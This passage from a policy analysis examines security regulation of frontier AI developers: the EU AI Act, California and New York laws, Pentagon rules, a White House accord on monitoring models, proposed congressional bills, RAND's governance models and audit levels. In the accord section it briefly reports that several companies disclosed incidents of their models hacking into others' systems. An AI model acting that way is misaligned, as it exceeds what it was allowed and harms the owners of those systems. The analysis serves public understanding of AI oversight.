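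Fear of theft probably explains the basic level of protection. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and much of that value depends on models that a thief could copy. Yet that fear doesn't obviously justify the highest levels of security. If the firm in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example stood to lose €10 billion, it would spend only about €50 million, a tiny fraction of Nevo's estimate for SL5 data centres. The example's other numbers are invented, so the comparison is very rough, but it shows why a company might protect its weights well and still remain far below SL5.

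All three developers' 2025 plans also allowed them to relax or reconsider their protections if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. A company worried only about its own losses would have little reason to include such a clause, because a rival's poor security doesn't make the company's own model less valuable to a thief. The clause makes more sense if the company also wants to prevent harm to the public but, as Nevo argued, fears falling behind rivals that spend less.

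The first of these plans appeared in 2023, before any law required them, so law can't directly explain them. Companies had recently made promises to the White House, so they may have hoped to avoid or influence future rules. Laws in the EU and California have since made some security commitments compulsory, which makes it harder to tell why companies improve them now. In June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that government would force developers to go further, and described strong incentives for them to do little beyond their existing measures.

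Demand from customers probably explains why developers protect customer data better than it explains why they protect model weights. If somebody steals the weights of the model behind a bank's alert assistant, the assistant keeps working and the bank may lose nothing, whereas the theft of the bank's prompts could force it to notify its customers. A bank choosing between developers therefore has more reason to ask how they protect its data than whether they protect their weights to SL4.

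### Rules, attackers or more AI

Firms might be spending more because of standards and regulation, because attackers have become more dangerous, or because they have more AI to protect. Each explanation leads to a different prediction, but the surveys lack the data needed to test them properly.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Spending rises faster on systems that a rule covers than on similar ones it doesn't | Managers cite rules, but nobody has made the comparison |
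| Growing threats | Spending rises fastest at firms that attackers target | Firms that had been attacked had more defences, but the order is unclear |
| Wider use of AI | Spending rises with the number of AI systems, even if spending on each stays the same | Many firms expect more AI to raise costs, but don't report spending per system |

Firms are worried about attackers who use AI. Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026) reports that 96% of 500 senior security leaders surveyed by EY, which sells security consulting, considered AI-enabled attacks a significant threat. In the SANS survey, 45% of organisations had confirmed such an attack in the past year and another 33% suspected one. But a criminal who uses AI to write a convincing email is attacking a bank's staff, and the bank might respond with training or better login checks, which would raise its security budget without protecting its fraud-detection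 model. Worried firms don't always change their priorities either. Only 16% of the leaders in the SANS survey had shifted their priorities towards protection against AI-enabled threats, while 63% had shifted towards using AI for defence.

Wider use of AI may explain more of the increase. The professional association ISACA reports in *The AI Security Gap* that 90% of the people it polled believed employees in their organisation used AI. BCG asked security leaders how AI adoption would affect their total security spending over the next three to five years. About half expected a temporary increase, 15% expected a lasting rise in the growth rate, and 18% thought AI would mostly move money between categories. In BCG's view, companies are raising their budgets largely because they have more AI systems to secure.

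Higher spending on AI security doesn't necessarily make any system safer. If a bank spends €20,000 a year protecting each of its ten models, its total is €200,000. If it adds five more with the same protection, the total rises by 50% to €300,000. A survey would record a large increase in AI security spending, although no model was better protected than before. If a rule then made the bank spend €22,000 on each model, the total would be €330,000, but only €30,000 of the €130,000 increase would be due to the rule.

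Most of the evidence that rules raise security spending concerns what organisations intend to do. Business Today's *AI governance gap* (2026) reports a survey by Sprinto, a compliance software company, in which more than 70% of organisations said they were tracking AI regulations and preparing to comply. Tracking regulations may require little spending beyond a lawyer's time. BCG attributes the growth in security budgets to both AI and compliance but doesn't separate their effects.

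No published study appears to isolate the effect of a rule on ML-specific spending. Researchers could get closer by comparing banks' credit models, which the AI Act covers, with their fraud detection models, which it exempts. Many banks have both, and the two need similar kinds of testing. Suppose a bank spent €40,000 a year on testing each model before the rule, then €80,000 on the credit model and €50,000 on the fraud model afterwards. If spending on both would otherwise have grown by the same percentage, the rule raised spending on the credit model by 80/50 − 1 = 60%.

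The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A specialist hired to test the credit model might also test the fraud model, which would hide part of the rule's effect. Or the bank might move its only specialist from the fraud model to the credit model, and the rule would seem to raise spending when it had mostly changed which model got tested. Researchers would need both the bank's total testing budget and its spending on each model, but most firms don't yet record either.

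## Who can enforce security rules on AI developers, and with what penalties?

A comparison between banks' credit and fraud models will have to wait, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Other rules already apply to frontier developers, and lawmakers have proposed more. Some of these rules cover security, meaning protection against people who want to steal a model or tamper with it, and others cover how the model behaves. A developer could pass every test of its model's behaviour while keeping the weights on a poorly protected server.

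| Regime | Security duty | Who must comply | Who checks | Sanction | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resist attacks such as data poisoning and evasion | Mainly providers of the systems | Usually the provider; national authorities can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of the largest models | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of the model | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
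| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No routine check | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as in California | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
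| Section 1513 (US defence) | Follow a Pentagon framework that is still to come | Companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon | Undecided | Presumably loss of contracts | No deadline |
| White House Accord | None on theft; controls on model behaviour | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor that the company hires | None | Auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
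| Three bills in Congress | Mainly model testing; unclear on theft | Developers of advanced AI | Government evaluators or independent organisations | Power to block a model | Not law |

### The EU's powers

The security duty for high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish prEN 18282, but also gives a bank a reason to put off testing its credit model.

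National authorities will enforce the duty. For a bank's credit model, the financial supervisor will normally do this. That may increase security spending, since banks seem to have spent more on security when the ECB announced its stress test. But the Act doesn't require the supervisor to test the model by attacking it. Systems in use before the deadline are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty for years if later changes don't count as significant.

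The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, which it presumes pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. This is the clearest legal duty anywhere to protect model weights, though "adequate" is as vague as "appropriate" in the rule for high-risk systems.

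The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. A company that signs it must set a security goal, name the attackers it intends to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt measures to match. It must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the legal duty.

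Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, appoint outside experts, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the provider, but no such fine appears to be public so far. These legal powers are strong, but they fit model behaviour better than security, since testing a model may not reveal whether a technician could steal a copy. The Act gives the office access to documents and to the model, including source code, but doesn't expressly provide for visits to a provider's premises.

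### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

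This means that a developer that promises SL4 security but delivers only SL3 breaks the law, while one that promises SL2 and delivers it does not, even though its weights are less safe. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both developers to promise less.

California doesn't routinely inspect developers or require them to hire an auditor. An earlier bill would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the people most likely to reveal that a developer has broken a promise. Companies must report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of model weights counts only if it results in injury or death, so they probably wouldn't have to report a spy quietly copying a model.

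New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish and follow a plan. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That department already enforces a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, so it has more relevant experience than most state agencies. The effect of these laws will depend largely on how the states use their powers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

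### The Pentagon's missing framework

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. The framework's scope, set out in the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), is unusually broad. It must cover data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and theft, and apply to model weights, training data and evaluation software. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military work.

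The framework is supposed to extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon's requirements could become a standard for the wider market because it buys so much. But the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Neither the update nor a draft framework appears to be public. A month after the update was due, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside checks, so CMMC now relies on self-assessment for most suppliers.

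CMMC took almost six years to go from an act of Congress to its first contracts. At that pace, the AI framework would first appear in contracts near the end of 2031.

The section also directs the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development. This is reasonable, but it gives contractors an argument against almost any requirement, since most security measures slow someone's work.

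Some other provisions of the same act may produce results sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists one that requires a security policy for the AI systems the Pentagon itself uses, and another that requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA knows a great deal about such attackers, but developers wouldn't have to follow its guidance.

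### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the whole process.

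The accord treats cybersecurity mainly as something a model might threaten. The signatories promised to make sure their models don't hack into other people's systems, after several had disclosed such incidents. None of the reported terms requires a company to protect its model weights from theft. A company could ask its auditor to examine weight security too, which would be cheap while the auditor was already there.

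In December each company agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

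President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later, since the text refers to possible future legislation. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, haven't signed it.

Compliance with a June 2026 presidential order is also voluntary. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It gives officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). A company that wants government contracts may still find it hard to refuse the review.

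### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

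All three mainly concern what models can do and whether they are safe to release, and it is unclear how far any of them would require protection against theft. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work on site and could easily notice weak security, but that would not by itself give them the authority to order repairs. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and by then developers will probably have replaced every model they now sell.

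Developers are trying to influence the legislation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

### RAND's four models

None of these regimes was designed mainly to make frontier developers more secure. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes four models of what a regime with that aim might look like. It draws on a study of American security rules for chemicals, nuclear power, health care and other sectors, and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

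| Model | Main precedents | Who checks | Sanction | RAND's rating for security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | Chemical plants, nuclear power | Government inspectors and attack teams | Fines, suspension of training or release | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Cloud services, classified contracts | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of federal business | Medium |
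| Industry certification | Payment cards, the early electricity standards | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Existing information-sharing schemes | Nobody, unless the company asks | None | Low |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They found too little public data on security in the sectors they studied to say which kind of rule works best, and they spoke to few people who worked at AI companies.

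The first model would need a new law. A regulator would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. Developers that used more than 10^26 operations would have to write a plan for resisting foreign states, and government teams would try to break into their systems. They would also have to report thefts and other serious incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. A company that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical weakness. The worst violations would then bring a fine starting at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day they continued.

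The rules for chemical plants are the closest precedent. They applied only to sites with enough dangerous material, and each site wrote a plan to meet 18 required outcomes. They also show how a government regime can decay. The regulator went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and it can no longer enforce the rules because its legal authority expired in 2023.

Under the second model, a developer would need authorisation before federal agencies could use its AI models. An accredited assessor would test the developer's security, and the authorisation might last two years. This would close a gap in the present system. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developer doesn't have to apply the full set of controls to the environment where it builds them, so a thief or saboteur could attack there.

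RAND's example would require SL5 for models that handle secret intelligence. No company can yet buy that level of protection, so the government would have to either go without the models or grant exceptions. The Pentagon's retreat over CMMC suggests the government would grant exceptions.

The third model is a voluntary club in which developers would write common standards, hire approved auditors and publish a list of certified members. Members would have to accept the club's decisions. Mitch and colleagues think engineers might take such standards more seriously because their own companies had helped to write them. They doubt that the club could punish anyone, and argue that the industry bodies for electricity and payment cards both depended on government powers. That is true of electricity after 2005, but it describes payment cards poorly, because the card networks enforce their standard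 through contracts. The AI industry's main difficulty is that it has no equivalent of Visa to enforce a standard this way. A large cloud company could perhaps refuse to host an uncertified developer, but several cloud companies are also developers or invest in them.

The fourth model leaves decisions to the companies and offers them help, such as intelligence about foreign hackers, background checks on staff and government teams to test their defences. This could be valuable to a developer that already wants better security, since it can't easily find out what a foreign spy agency is planning. But the model doesn't make a developer spend money on security if it doesn't want to.

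### What an audit could establish

Three of the four models depend on somebody competent checking the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes in detail how to do this. Auditors would get access to confidential information, check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with the relevant standards. They would examine four kinds of risk: theft of models and user data, misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, and social effects such as addiction. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because those can be stolen too.

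The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Unlike RAND's SL scale, AALs don't measure a company's defences, so a very thorough audit could still find terrible security.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly examines a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
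| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and considers the company as a whole | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that only 40 employees can copy its weights. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the list of names that the company supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview staff and compare the list with records from the servers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not hidden a second copy of the weights somewhere else. (The example is invented, but it shows why the top level is so hard to reach.)

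An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. If the developer moved its weights to a new data centre, the finding about the 40 employees would lapse at once, and a new check would follow.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the companies they audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they might benefit from it. The safeguards are still worth taking seriously, because the plant owner in the Croatian study kept hiring assessors until one approved the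 plant.

### Inspection, sanctions and scope

The history of self-assessment by defence suppliers suggests that security rules need independent checks. Mitch and colleagues found the same in American health care, where organisations mostly assessed themselves until the government started auditing a sample. The audits revealed widespread non-compliance, including a lack of basic safeguards for electronic records.

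By this test, no current regime does well on the security of model weights. The AI Office can investigate but doesn't have to do so regularly. California relies on companies' own statements and on whistleblowers. The accord requires an outside auditor, but the company picks the auditor, and the audit covers model behaviour. The Pentagon has yet to say who would check its contractors.

Sanctions vary far more. The table shows the largest fines for an imaginary developer with revenue of $50 billion a year.

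| Rule | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAND's example, with its suggested cap of 2% of revenue | $1 billion | 7 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

If good security cost this developer an extra $200 million a year, the European fine would make the spending worthwhile if the developer thought that going without it carried at least a 13% chance each year of paying the maximum. California would have to prove 200 violations every year for its fine to have the same effect. British firms seemed to respond to a large maximum fine that the regulator hardly ever used, so the AI Office may not need to fine many companies. California's penalty is too small to deter a company this size in the same way, although a public lawsuit might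 hurt it more than the fine.

The power to stop a sale is even stronger, judging by the cars that Volkswagen and Porsche withdrew. The AI Office has that power now, and all three bills would give it to the US government. The threat is credible only if officials would use it on a model that millions of people and many government agencies depend on.

The frontier rules are strongest in defining what they cover. Electricity companies could decide that none of their equipment was critical, but a developer can't easily understate the computing power it used, because there are bills for the chips and electricity. Developers can still limit their obligations in less obvious ways. Under the European code and the Californian law, they decide how strong an attacker they will try to stop. They can avoid the Pentagon's framework by not selling to the Pentagon, and the accord by not signing it. A fixed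 threshold will also miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, because better methods let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. None of the frontier rules covers the bank's fraud model.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is about cost. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict standards could favour rich companies and keep small ones out. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford an audit, but the cost matters more for smaller developers. RAND gives the example of requiring yearly audits for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, training a model at that threshold costs only about $175,000. The Pentagon estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost a small firm about $35,000 a year, so an audit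 at that price would add a fifth to the cost of training. A regulator could avoid the problem by raising the threshold. This would pose little risk to the public, since much more capable models are already free to download.

Critics also worry that security will slow American or European developers while Chinese ones carry on. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of a developer's lead a theft would erase. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, and that better security would delay its work by two weeks a year but cut the yearly chance of losing its model from 20% to 5%. If a theft wiped out the lead, the security would save an average of 0.15 × 26 = 3.9 weeks a year, more than the two weeks of delay. With a lead of only two months, it would save about 1.3 weeks and wouldn't be worth the delay on these grounds alone. Section 1513's weighing of costs could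 therefore favour strict security for the most advanced models and lighter rules for the rest, provided the Pentagon considers losses from theft as carefully as it considers delays.

Audits can themselves create a security risk, because an auditor who knows the weak points of five leading developers is an excellent target for a spy. An unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's account. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, and publishing only a summary. Financial auditors and penetration testers already work in similar ways. This reduces the risk, but a public that sees only a summary is less able to criticise the company and has to trust the auditor, so somebody has to inspect the auditors too.

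Finding enough people with the right skills may be the hardest part of enforcement. American health regulators at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, and delays in approving cloud services led some agencies to use uncertified ones. Mitch and colleagues also cite tests of the scanning tools used for payment-card certification. Some of the tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure firms got certificates.

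Oversight is more manageable because there are few frontier developers. TSA expects to spend 84 hours a year overseeing each pipeline operator. Even if each frontier developer needed fifty times as many hours, overseeing ten would take 42,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time staff. A government could find 20 people, perhaps by borrowing some from the agencies that already test defence contractors' networks. Keeping them would be harder, because the companies they inspected could offer them far higher salaries.
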